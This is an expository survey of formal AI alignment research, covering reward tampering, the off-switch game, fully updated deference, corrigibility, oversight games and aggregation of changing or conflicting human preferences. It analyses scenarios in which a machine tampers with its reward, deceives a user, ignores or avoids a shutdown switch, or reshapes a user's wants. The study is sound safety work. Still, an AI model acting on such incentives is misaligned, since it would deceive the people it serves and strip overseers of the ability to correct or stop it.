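The more surprising result assumes a much easier world. At most a few signals are false, the robot can always get from one place to another, it can stay in any place, and good places are common. Suppose the robot has visited ten places and is told that at most two of the readings are false. It calculates which place has the highest expected true reward and stays there. But in one world that fits all its readings, this place is the worst, worth 0.1 per step, and the place with the lowest reading is worth 1. The robot then earns 0.9 less per step than it could, forever, and so does a robot that simply seeks high readings.

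This is a worst case, so it doesn't show that treating readings as evidence is useless. A Bayesian robot with an accurate prior does as well on average as anyone could with the same readings. But more time doesn't help, because staying in the shower never produces evidence that the shower reading is false.

The same paper's solution is to let the robot learn about a place from elsewhere, for instance from stories or a person's careful evaluation. If signals received in at most q places are false, and the robot can learn the reward of every place from more than 2q places, a majority vote always gives the right answer. With three unreliable places, seven reports are enough, because at least four must be correct. One place that the designers know to be reliable is also enough, as long as the robot can learn about every other place from there. Everitt and colleagues proved that the robot then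 learns the true reward function in finite expected time and its average regret tends to zero.

The proof uses a random walk, so its upper limit on the learning time is very loose. With ten places, four actions and an average of at most five steps between any two places, the limit is about 21 billion steps. The majority vote assumes that false signals depend on where the robot is. That makes sense for a broken sensor, but a person who is wrong about what is good for them will give the same wrong answer everywhere. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such errors probably need different assumptions.

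*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) applies a similar idea to people's approval of single actions. The machine takes one action but asks for feedback on another, chosen separately. Suppose pressing a hidden button adds 5 to every score. If the machine asked about the action it took, pressing the button would appear to earn 5 extra points. With separate choices, the 5 points go to whichever action it asks about, so pressing the button gains no advantage. This works when tampering changes all scores equally, but a machine that could raise the score for one particular question might still benefit.

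### When the signal looks like the goal

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) raise a more basic problem in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. When people send a high reward to show that they are satisfied, the machine has to work out what satisfied them. It may conclude that they wanted the high reward to be sent, and no observation can refute this.

For example, suppose a machine's work earns an average score of 0.9. One hypothesis is that people care about the work, and the other is that they care about the score. Both fit every score the machine has received. If the machine could fix the score at 1 and go on working just as well, it would lose nothing under the first hypothesis and gain 0.1 under the second. Even a 1% probability for the second hypothesis makes tampering worthwhile, unless it has a downside, such as losing the real scores the machine still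 needs to improve its work. If the machine had to stop working to tamper, it would tamper only if it gave the second hypothesis a probability above 90%.

The danger therefore depends on the prior and on how easily the machine can tamper. Designers could assign the second hypothesis zero probability, but they would then have to define good work without referring to the signal, which is difficult in much the same way as defining "asking" and "parent".

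### Distorting what people see

Even a machine with a correct model of every signal has a reason to make people's behaviour more informative. People often want this, since it leads the machine to ask questions. But Everitt and colleagues note that it could also lead a machine to interrogate someone by force.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious way for this to go wrong. In one example, a user choosing between two computers cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics processors, but only a little about the brand of its ordinary processor. Neither computer is built for graphics processors. If the assistant shows this truthfully, the user's choice reveals only which brand they prefer. If the assistant makes one computer look as if it is built for graphics processors, the choice reveals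 the more important preference, which the assistant can use when it later chooses for the user.

So the assistant may do best by deceiving the user, even though they have exactly the same reward function. It no longer has this reason to deceive if it and the user can message each other freely, or if the user picks between the two computers according to an agreed code. Emmons and colleagues think such codes are implausible and note that asking about every decision would be a burden.

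People's mistakes can give an assistant another reason to withhold information. Suppose a user must pick one of two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values. A summary only tells the user which setting is better, so the user expects that setting to be worth 4. A Boltzmann chooser with β = 1 earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, because the user makes more mistakes when the manual shows a difference of only 1. An assistant that knows this will withhold the manual.

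An assistant can also hide things to pass on what it knows. In another of the examples, it shortens a list of a program's available versions by removing those that won't work on the user's computer. A user who knows the assistant does this learns more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues proved that people can keep accurate probabilities about the world despite such interference if they know the assistant's policy or have an accurate prior over it. A user without that knowledge may think the shortened list is complete, and the assistant will then learn from someone whose beliefs it has distorted.

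## Staying safe before the purpose is known

A machine that has not yet learned what people want can still avoid harm if it lets them approve, correct or stop what it does. In Russell's proposal, this deference is supposed to follow from the machine's uncertainty, because people have information about θ* that the machine lacks. The strength of this deference depends on how much the machine still has to learn and how well people judge.

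### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a robot three options. It can act at once, which has a value U to a person, but the robot doesn't know U. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner. The assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value from −40 to 60, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks first, and the owner approves exactly when the value is positive, the owner will approve 60% of the time. The average value in those cases is 30, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Asking is worth 8 more because the owner rejects the 40% of bookings with negative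 value, which average −20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a person who judges perfectly is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot gains only because the person's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the assistant off at random 40% of the time, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6.

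If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, good bookings contribute 18(1 − ε), because the owner sometimes rejects them, and bad bookings contribute −8ε, because the owner sometimes approves them. Asking is then worth 18 − 26ε. The assistant should still ask if ε is below 8/26, or about 0.31, because asking is then worth more than 10.

The same calculation works for other beliefs. Let G be the amount the good cases add to the average and L the amount the bad cases subtract from it. Acting is worth G − L and deferring is worth (1 − ε)G − εL, so deferring is better when ε is below L/(G + L).

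People usually make more mistakes when little is at stake, and those mistakes do less harm. Suppose the owner is a Boltzmann chooser who approves a booking of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βU)), where β = 0.1. This owner makes the wrong choice about 14% of the time, mostly on hotels that are neither very good nor very bad, and asking is worth about 16.5. If the owner had the same 14% error rate whatever the stakes, asking would be worth 14.4.

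### How deference fades

Suppose the assistant then learns that the booking is worth between 5 and 15. Acting is still worth 10. A perfect owner would always approve, so asking is also worth 10. If the owner errs with probability ε, asking is worth 10(1 − ε), so any human error makes asking worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the limiting case, in which a robot that is certain of U should defer only to a person who never errs.

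They also give a formula for the cases in between. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person approves an action of value U, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the person's approval depends strongly on U. The second term is what the robot would lose if the person overruled it equally often but at random. With μ = 10 and the Boltzmann owner above, deferring gains about 6 when σ is 30 and loses about 2.3 when σ is 5.

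Designers could try to preserve deference by keeping the robot more uncertain than its evidence justifies. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this made the robot less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Neth considers a more confident assistant, which thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40, and asking an owner who never errs is worth 40.5, so the assistant should stop asking once the owner's error rate exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. Real answers could easily be less reliable than that, since the assistant may mishear and people may lie or deceive themselves about what they want.

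If the assistant's belief is accurate, it is right not to ask, although asking would be worth only slightly less (39.7 at an error rate of 2%). But if the true range is −40 to 60 and the owner errs 5% of the time, the assistant still books without asking, which is worth 10, when asking would have been worth 16.7. Whether the assistant defers therefore depends on its prior. Neth objects that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying people's preferences correctly, and that specifying the right prior is probably just as hard.

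An assistant that could ask and then ignore the answer would never do worse by asking, as long as asking used no resources. But at an error rate of 2%, it would book the hotel even if the owner said no.

Neth's other reason for doubt is that a machine may not value information at all. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never hurts a decision-maker that maximises expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. A machine that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may prefer to avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and a machine that assigns any probability to updating wrongly will, in some situation, do best to refuse free information. This shows that Good's guarantee can fail, but not how often it would in practice.

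### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had other sources, it might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, regards this as a basic flaw in the proposal. The objection appears in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment.

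In the entry's example, a machine has three equally likely candidate purposes and starts to pursue the first. It sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button and concludes that the first purpose is wrong, which leaves the other two at 50% each. Suppose that after a shutdown the programmers would score 60 as measured by the true purpose, whichever it is. If the machine instead guesses between the two, it scores 100 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Guessing therefore scores 50 on average, less than the 60 expected after a shutdown, so the machine does better to let the programmers switch it off.

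But the machine can also stay on, watch people until it knows which purpose is right, and then achieve 100. If it expects to learn the answer later, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

Designers might try to make the machine believe that it can't learn the purpose by watching people. Arbital points out that this undermines the original argument, in which the machine accepts shutdown because it expects people to act differently depending on which purpose is right. If they do, their behaviour is evidence about the purpose.

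Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) records Russell's reply to Yudkowsky that staying on to observe is itself an action and may be harmful, for example if the machine is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. By the off-switch theorem, the machine should therefore propose staying on and let people decide, unless it is certain what they would say.

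This works for people who judge perfectly. If the machine thinks people sometimes err and is confident that staying on is good for them, it is like the assistant that knows the hotel is worth between 5 and 15.

A stronger reply is that a machine that has converged on the true purpose no longer needs correcting. If that purpose is among its candidates and it interprets people correctly, it will learn what they want, and it will resist a shutdown only when the shutdown is a mistake. Russell said that a machine could become certain of a very bad purpose only if its prior had excluded the alternatives. He added that even a prior that excludes θ* might be good enough if it includes a purpose that would give people 99.9% of the value.

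Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. It then acts on the average of the purposes it still considers possible. He expects this average to be disastrously far from what people want under any learning rule anyone knows how to state. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of people that nobody can correct.

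Russell's reply is sound if the premises about the candidates and the human model hold. But people want an off switch mainly in case those premises are false, and the reply offers no protection then.

### Deference under a wrong prior

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a small example of this failure. (CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.) A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The two values of θ are equally likely. The person knows θ and gives the machine orders, which it treats as evidence about θ.

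One machine in ten has a programming error that reverses a sign, so it calculates the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. It therefore chooses the risky action whatever probability it assigns to each value of θ. In 5% of cases, the machine is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is 0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05.

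Adding an off switch doesn't help. If the person orders a shutdown after the faulty machine has begun the risky action, the machine assigns a value of 0 to stopping and either 2 or 54 to continuing, depending on θ, so it continues. It is still uncertain about θ, but continuing has the higher value either way. Carey notes that a wrong prior can have the same effect. The off-switch theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that the machine's beliefs about the person's reward are correct.

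People can also lose control of a robot whose prior contains no error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac connect this problem to their inference ceiling, because the ceiling can leave a person unable to get the wide shape, whatever that person does.

### Obedience and value

The simplest way to keep a machine under control would be to make it follow every order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes what would be lost by doing so. In each round of its model, the person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to obey.

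A robot that acts on its posterior over the reward provably does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, provided its model is correct. The best robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. As a robot's estimate of the reward approaches the truth, it comes to obey only the optimal orders. If 80% of the person's orders are optimal, the robot will eventually disobey the other 20%.

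The result changes when the robot has the wrong list of features. In simulations with ten actions and ten relevant features, robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than robots with the correct list, and still did better than blindly obedient ones. Robots with missing features were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than blindly obedient ones.

A robot may keep disobeying an order because the order isn't optimal under any candidate reward function it has. Suppose a car can drive at 30, 50 or 70 km/h and models the owner's reward as a fixed weight times the speed. If the weight is positive, 70 is best, and if it is negative, 30 is best. No weight makes 50 the single best speed. An owner who wants 50 because of the road surface can order it a hundred times, and the car will keep choosing 30 or 70.

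Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. The robot obeys the first ten orders regardless of its own estimate. For each order, it calculates whether it would have obeyed if it had received only that order and had adopted the reward parameters that make the order most probable. A robot with the right features should almost always find that it would have obeyed, so if it often finds otherwise, it is probably missing a feature, and it obeys every order from then on. In the simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing features without harming the others.

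Carey describes a failure that the test doesn't catch. Suppose the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and performs the bad one whenever it tries to do either. It sees the person choose what looks like the same action every time, predicts this perfectly and passes the test. Then it performs the bad action forever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot will never obey a shutdown order.

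### A switch that doesn't depend on the prior

The faulty machine in Carey's game ignores the off switch because it decides for itself whether to obey. If the designers hard-code the machine to shut down whenever the person says so, the person can order the safe action first, then a shutdown if the machine disobeys. A correct machine takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one starts the risky action and is shut down, earning 0. The average payoff is 0.9 instead of −1.05.

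This works only if the machine can't avoid situations in which the switch is available. If the faulty machine can reach the risky action by another route, it does, because the person might otherwise stop it.

A large reward for shutting down would remove this motive, but correct machines would then shut down too and be of no use. Designers could instead give the machine a reward exactly equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down, an idea called utility indifference. In the version Carey analyses, the machine's behaviour then depends on tiny differences in reward. It leaves the switch alone if it would lose slightly more than it gains by avoiding it. But if it can gain slightly by using the switch's parts for something else, it avoids the switch, and the expected result is negative again.

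Carey recommends giving the machine a small shutdown module whose code people can verify. Even if its prior and reward function were wrong, the machine would have a slight incentive to keep the module working. The designers would then have to get one small component right instead of everything. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but does not provide a design.

### When acting alone can't hurt the person

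In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) look for conditions under which a machine can gain by asking less often without doing harm. In their model, a pretrained machine proposes an action at each step. A control layer on the machine's side chooses between "play", which carries out the proposal, and "ask". At the same time, the person chooses between "trust" and "oversee". The person can change or stop the action only if the machine asks and the person oversees.

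They assume that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that each side's value is the sum of a shared potential Φ, which depends on both policies, and a private term that depends only on the other side's policy:

V_machine = Φ(π_machine, π_person) + U_machine(π_person)

V_person = Φ(π_machine, π_person) + U_person(π_machine)

By the local alignment theorem, if the machine switches from asking to playing in one state and its own value does not fall, the person can't be worse off. The person's policy hasn't changed, so U_machine is the same as before, and Φ can't have fallen. The person's value changes by the change in Φ plus any change in U_person, and under the ask-burden assumption, U_person does not fall when the machine stops asking.

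The ask-burden assumption is reasonable if questions are mostly a nuisance. It could fail if people benefit from being asked, for example if answering questions helps a doctor maintain their skills.

Designers can satisfy both assumptions by giving the machine and the person the same reward. But the theorem then becomes trivial, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge, because whatever raises the machine's value raises the person's by the same amount.

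They also prove a weaker version for rewards that differ. If each side's reward is within κ of a common reward, and the machine loses nothing by switching from asking to playing, the person can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) from the switch. With κ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this limit is 4, compared with a total of 100 for a reward of 1 at every step. An error as large as the one in Carey's game would make κ 52 and the limit at least 208, which is more than anyone could lose in that game.

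In one experiment, the machine had learned a route through a grid before the researchers added lava to it. The machine and a simulated person each received a penalty of 50 when the machine entered lava, and 0.1 for each question and each act of oversight. The person knew where the lava was but not how to reach the goal, and corrected the machine by choosing a safe move at random. The machine learned to ask near the lava, and the person learned to oversee it there. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and the machine still reached the goal. A second experiment used language models for both the machine and the person, in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock.

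The designers had to specify in advance which actions were unsafe. The two sides also learned by entering lava many times, which is acceptable only in a simulation.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Suppose a machine stands in a hall with two doors. One leads to a room where it gets a reward of 1 each day forever, and the other to a trap it can never leave, where it gets no reward. Nothing in the hall shows which door is which, and the machine gets no reward while it waits.

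Someone who knew which door was safe would earn T in T days. Let q be the probability that the machine ever chooses the left door first. If the trap is on the left, the machine's expected regret is at least qT. If the trap is on the right, its expected regret is at least (1 − q)T, because with probability 1 − q it chooses the right door first or stays in the hall, and it earns nothing either way. These two bounds add up to T, so one of them is at least T/2, and no learner can guarantee that its average regret per day will shrink to zero.

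More time or a better algorithm can't change this, because the machine gets its first evidence from the step it can't undo. If it could escape the trap in a day, it could try a door, and its total regret would never exceed 2.

The problem is the same when the machine understands the world but not the purpose. For example, a robot making space for a greenhouse can cut down an old tree or demolish a shed, but it doesn't know which one the owner treasures. Neth borrows a larger example from Russell, a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. A machine that is confident in the plan but slightly unsure whether it would understand people's answer may go ahead without asking.

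### Asking an adviser

A machine in the hall could avoid the trap if someone who knew the doors advised it. In Vanessa Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the learner can hand over individual decisions to an adviser who avoids traps, and it watches what the adviser does. Kosoy proved a limit on regret that holds even in worlds with traps, if there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses.

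In the hall, the machine has to ask the adviser only once. In a larger world, it can take over more decisions as it learns which actions are safe, so the adviser has less to do.

A machine that relies on an adviser to avoid traps needs that adviser to be very reliable. If the adviser is wrong about one trap in 100, a machine that faces 100 traps has only a 37% chance of avoiding them all. People know the traps of ordinary life, such as shredders and bleach, but they may know much less about actions that only a very capable machine can take.

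### Assuming the worst

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed a pessimistic agent, which keeps a set of plausible models of the world and judges each policy by the worst result any of them predicts. Suppose the hall also has a chair on which the machine can safely earn 0.5 a day, and the evidence so far makes it 97% likely that the left door is the good one. A machine that averages over its models values the left door at 0.97 a day and takes it. A pessimistic machine that considers every model at least 1% likely to be true values the door at 0 and stays on the chair.

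The designers have to choose how improbable a model must be before the machine ignores it. With a cutoff of 5%, the machine would take the door and accept a 3% chance of the trap. With a cutoff of 1%, it would be safe but would probably give up 0.5 a day forever, because it would never try the door and learn whether the trap is there.

To keep the agent from getting stuck like this, Cohen and Hutter let it hand decisions to a mentor. They proved that its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that it asks for help less and less often. If it is pessimistic enough, it will also very likely never cause a kind of event that has not happened before. This protects against disasters that the designers didn't think of, but it could also rule out a new cure. The protection also requires that at least one of the agent's models predict the danger.

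### Keeping options open

If people will eventually specify what they want, a machine can prepare for several possibilities in the meantime. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) compares this to a taxi driver without a passenger, who waits where many customers are likely to appear. In the paper's version of the assistance game, the person reveals the whole reward function at a random time, and the machine can learn nothing about it before then.

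They proved that the value of the machine's policy is the sum of two parts. The first is the average reward, over all candidate purposes, that it collects before the person speaks. The second is its ability to achieve whatever purpose it then receives, again averaged over the candidates. If the person speaks with a fixed probability p at each step, the best policy maximises an ordinary reward function,

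R′(s) = (1 − p) E[R(s)] + p E[V*(s)],

with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Here V*(s) is the most that the machine could achieve from state s once it knew the purpose.

For example, suppose a robot can permanently turn a spare room into either a nursery or a workshop. The right choice is worth 1 a day, and the wrong choice or an empty room is worth 0. Each morning, with probability p, the owner says which they want. If γ = 0.99 and both choices are equally likely to be right, the robot should wait if p is above about 1%, meaning it expects an answer within about 100 days. If it is 90% sure that the owner wants a nursery, it should wait only if p is above about 8%, meaning it expects an answer within about 12 days.

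The machine becomes less likely to wait as it grows more confident, even if its confidence comes from a wrong prior. If it expects no answer, it maximises the average reward.

Keeping options open can also conflict with keeping people in control. Turner and colleagues warn that a machine that tries to preserve its own ability to achieve goals may prevent people from correcting it, or may go where they can't easily reach it. Their theorems avoid this difficulty by assuming that the machine's actions don't affect when the person speaks.

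An earlier method by Turner and others, called attainable utility preservation, partly addresses the problem. It penalizes the machine whenever an action changes its ability to achieve a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages the machine from acquiring power and from actions like pushing a crate into a corner where nobody can get it out. But doing nothing isn't always safe, because a robot that waits for instructions while a pipe bursts will lose options too.

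## Whether there is one purpose to converge to

Every theorem about learning θ* requires that θ* have a true value, because otherwise there is nothing to converge to. A machine that keeps its options open until people say what they want similarly depends on their wanting something definite. But people's wants change, people disagree with each other, and one person may hold values that can't be compared on a single scale.

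### Serving someone whose wants change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. She may be sincere both times, so a better model of how she chooses would not determine which request the assistant should follow.

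The paper, which Russell co-wrote, lets θ change from step to step and lets the machine's actions affect it. Unlike a machine that tampers with evidence, such a machine can change the purpose itself. The designers therefore have to decide whether the person's wants before, during or after the change should count.

In another of the paper's examples, a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he dislikes them and would score each one at −100. After seeing one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and scores each one at 100, but he returns to his old self if the system stops showing them. Suppose the system runs for ten steps and doing nothing scores 0. Showing him a conspiracy theory at every step is worth −1,000 by his original standards and 1,000 by his final ones. If each step is scored by the standards he holds when it begins, the total is −100 + 9 × 100 = 800.

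| Wants the machine serves | What it does to Bob | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Past (his wants at the start) | leaves him alone | if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one |
| Present (his wants at each step) | converts him | his first objection counts for only one step |
| Future (his wants at the end) | converts him | his first objection counts for nothing |
| Reflective (what he would want after careful thought) | depends on what counts as careful thought | somebody else has to decide that |

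Russell proposed that a machine serve people's past wants, to stop it from changing their tastes. But if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and happens to lose interest, a machine that serves his past wants will draw him back in. Such a machine may also change people in ways they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. A machine that serves this ambition encourages him to become a poet, and he then scores every further step of that life at −10.

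Designers might instead limit how far ahead the machine plans. Converting Bob yields a gain only from the third step, so a machine that looks two steps ahead has no reason to do it. However, clickbait yields a gain at once and loses the user's trust later, so a short-sighted machine prefers it. Carroll and colleagues also consider machines that serve present wants, in cases with two possible sets of wants and no way back from the second. They prove that if the second set brings a higher average reward in the long run, the machine will bring about the change once it plans far enough ahead.

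Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that machines will influence what people want and try to set limits on it. One limit, on reflective wants, requires that the person not be too dissatisfied with what happened, judging by the wants they end up with. On its own, this limit would allow Bob's conversion, because the converted Bob has no complaint. Another limit is a budget for influence. At each step, the designers measure the distance between the person's expected wants under the machine and those under a baseline policy, and the distances must add up to less than B.

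A small budget would protect Bob, but a lasting change of 0.01 uses up a budget of 1 after 100 steps, even if the change is for the better. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline, which would allow for such improvements. The formula also compares averages, so it might register no influence from a machine that was equally likely to push Bob to either of two opposite extremes.

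Many changes in what people want are less troubling than Bob's, because people are only finding out what they like. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a machine that aims at what a person would want if they knew more. This model fits someone who discovers a taste for olives, because they had the same θ* all along. It doesn't fit someone who takes up a new way of life or adapts to an oppressive or addictive environment, because their later wants are no better informed than their earlier ones.

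For those cases, a fixed rule such as "serve the wants of the moment" would restore a single target, but behaviour can't show which rule is right. A violin student who hates the first lesson and later comes to love playing could have the same scores as Bob, yet many people would want the machine to encourage the student. A formula that uses only the scores must treat the two cases the same way. Carroll and colleagues assume the machine already knows every reward function and how each action changes it, so further learning would not remove the difficulty.

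### Combining what several people want

Suppose three friends share a robot that cooks one dinner for all of them, and it knows their preferences exactly:

- Ann prefers curry to pasta, and pasta to soup.
- Ben prefers pasta to soup, and soup to curry.
- Cara prefers soup to curry, and curry to pasta.

Ann and Cara prefer curry to pasta, Ann and Ben prefer pasta to soup, and Ben and Cara prefer soup to curry. Whatever the robot cooks, two of the three friends would have preferred another dish. Watching them for another year won't help, because the robot has nothing left to learn about their rankings.

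Other ways of combining rankings also have problems. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof about rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. If such a rule follows unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options based only on how people rank those two, then it must make one person a dictator, whose preferences always prevail.

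A machine can avoid Arrow's result by using how strongly people prefer things as well as the order. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about this in 1955, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set out. Suppose that each person and the machine maximise expected utility, that they agree on the probabilities, and that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then the machine's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

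U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

For the three friends, the sums might look like this:

| | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Cara | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum with equal weights | 15 | 16 | 13 |
| Sum if Cara counts double | 20 | 16 | 23 |

With equal weights, the robot cooks pasta. If Cara counts double, it cooks soup, and if Ann counts double, it cooks curry. The theorem doesn't determine which weights to use. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that an impartial person would choose as if they were equally likely to be anyone.

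Equal weights settle the matter only if everyone's scores are on the same scale. Doubling all of Cara's scores has the same effect as doubling her weight, but it wouldn't change any choice she makes for herself, so her behaviour can't reveal the right scale. Money could serve as a common scale, but people with more of it would then tend to count for more.

Disagreement doesn't always produce a cycle. If the friends are setting a thermostat and each prefers temperatures closer to their own ideal, the middle person's ideal beats every other temperature in a majority vote. People can also use different decision rules for different questions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine that most users would enjoy a language model that writes out copyrighted stories, and suggest that the copyright holders might have a veto. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer to have many AI systems, each following standards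 that the people concerned have agreed on, rather than one system that maximises humanity's combined preferences.

Once people have agreed on a rule, it makes sense to ask whether the machine converges to it. But the rule has to come from somewhere other than the machine's evidence. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, concludes that this is a problem of governance, because a system can meet its objective perfectly and still serve one group at the expense of another.

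Researchers often leave the question open. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers about aligning AI with human values and found that 91% didn't specify whose values they meant. It also found that 53% treated values as fixed, but that figure is less reliable because the annotators agreed on this question only 51% of the time. The sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on training AI with human feedback, so it may not represent research on assistance games.

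### Values that no single scale can compare

Even one person's wants may not fit a reward function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. This person may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good.

A small improvement to one option shows the difference. If moving and staying were exactly equal, a slightly better flat at home would make the person prefer to stay. If they still don't prefer either option, no utility function can represent their preferences. It would have to give moving the same number as staying, both with and without the better flat, but also give staying with the better flat a higher number than staying without it.

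Some decision theorists argue that a rational person must be able to compare any two options, or others could exploit them. Suppose the person has the better flat and agrees to swap it for the move, having no preference between the two. They then agree to swap the move for staying in the original flat, again with no preference, and end up with a worse flat than they started with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that the person can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. Having given up the better flat, they would refuse the second swap.

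A machine that assumes a single utility function will misread such a person. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models someone with two utility functions, which could here represent freedom and security. When forced to choose, the person weighs one against the other, but the weight varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose staying scores 8 for freedom and 2 for security, and moving scores 2 and 8. The person stays whenever the weight on freedom is above one half, which might be half the time. A machine that uses the Boltzmann model would then infer that the person is indifferent, and it might choose for them based on a minor difference, such as the price of the flight.

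Such a person also seems to make mistakes, because their answers keep changing. In the off-switch game, human error weakens a machine's reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues proved that a machine certain of the person's utilities would never defer to someone who seems error-prone for this reason. They then let the person answer that the options are incomparable. With that change, if the person makes no real mistakes, no option is better for the machine than deferring. This is weaker than the original result, in which deferring was at least as good as every other option, because the machine may now be unable to compare deferring with acting.

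In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) doubts that allowing incomparable options solves the problem. Following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Spizzirri argues that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A machine can keep a list of options that no other option beats on every value, but it must eventually pick one. To do so, it has to apply a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking about every decision is impractical.

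Spizzirri's argument seems too pessimistic about ordinary tasks. If one option is better on every value, no weights are needed, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people readily trade quality against cost when they shop. For the few hard choices in someone's own life, they recommend that an assistant explain the options and let that person decide. The argument is stronger for a system that moderates online content, which has to balance free expression against users' safety in too many cases to consult somebody about each.

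Spizzirri also points out that a machine in an assistance game is uncertain about which utility function a person has, but not about whether they have one. If the person has none, then none of the machine's candidate functions is correct.

### From what people want to what a machine ought to do

Spizzirri's other main objection goes back to David Hume, who observed in the eighteenth century that facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do. Applied to a machine that learns from people, the argument runs as follows:

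1. The machine's evidence consists of facts about what people do and say.
2. Facts alone never imply what anyone ought to do.
3. So the machine's evidence alone can't tell it what it ought to do.

In Spizzirri's example, a person's choice of one option over another may express a deep commitment, a whim, social pressure or a misunderstanding, and it looks the same in every case. This example mixes two problems. Whether the choice was a whim is a fact about the person, and asking them again a week later may reveal it. But no further observation can answer whether the machine should give commitments priority over whims.

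The usual reply is to state the missing premise openly, as Russell does in his first principle, that the machine's objective is to realise human preferences. If the machine ought to serve what its owner wants, and its owner wants tea, then the machine ought to make tea. It can learn the factual premise, that its owner wants tea, from evidence.

Spizzirri answers that this only moves the gap. Assuming that people have a utility function worth maximising already takes a position on what matters, and if Berlin is right, that position is mistaken. But every argument about what a doctor or a teacher ought to do also needs some premise about what matters, and people can dispute that premise more easily when it is explicit. The objection therefore shows that a machine couldn't find its purpose by observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about irrational people had already ruled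 out mathematically, but it doesn't refute a theorem that includes the premise among its assumptions.

Spizzirri is mainly concerned about premises that designers fix permanently. In an assistance game, the machine updates its estimate of θ but never the framework that gives θ its meaning. Spizzirri would prefer systems whose values keep forming through interaction with people, but leaves open whether anyone can build them. Such a system would have no fixed target, so it is hard to see what a proof of convergence could establish about it.

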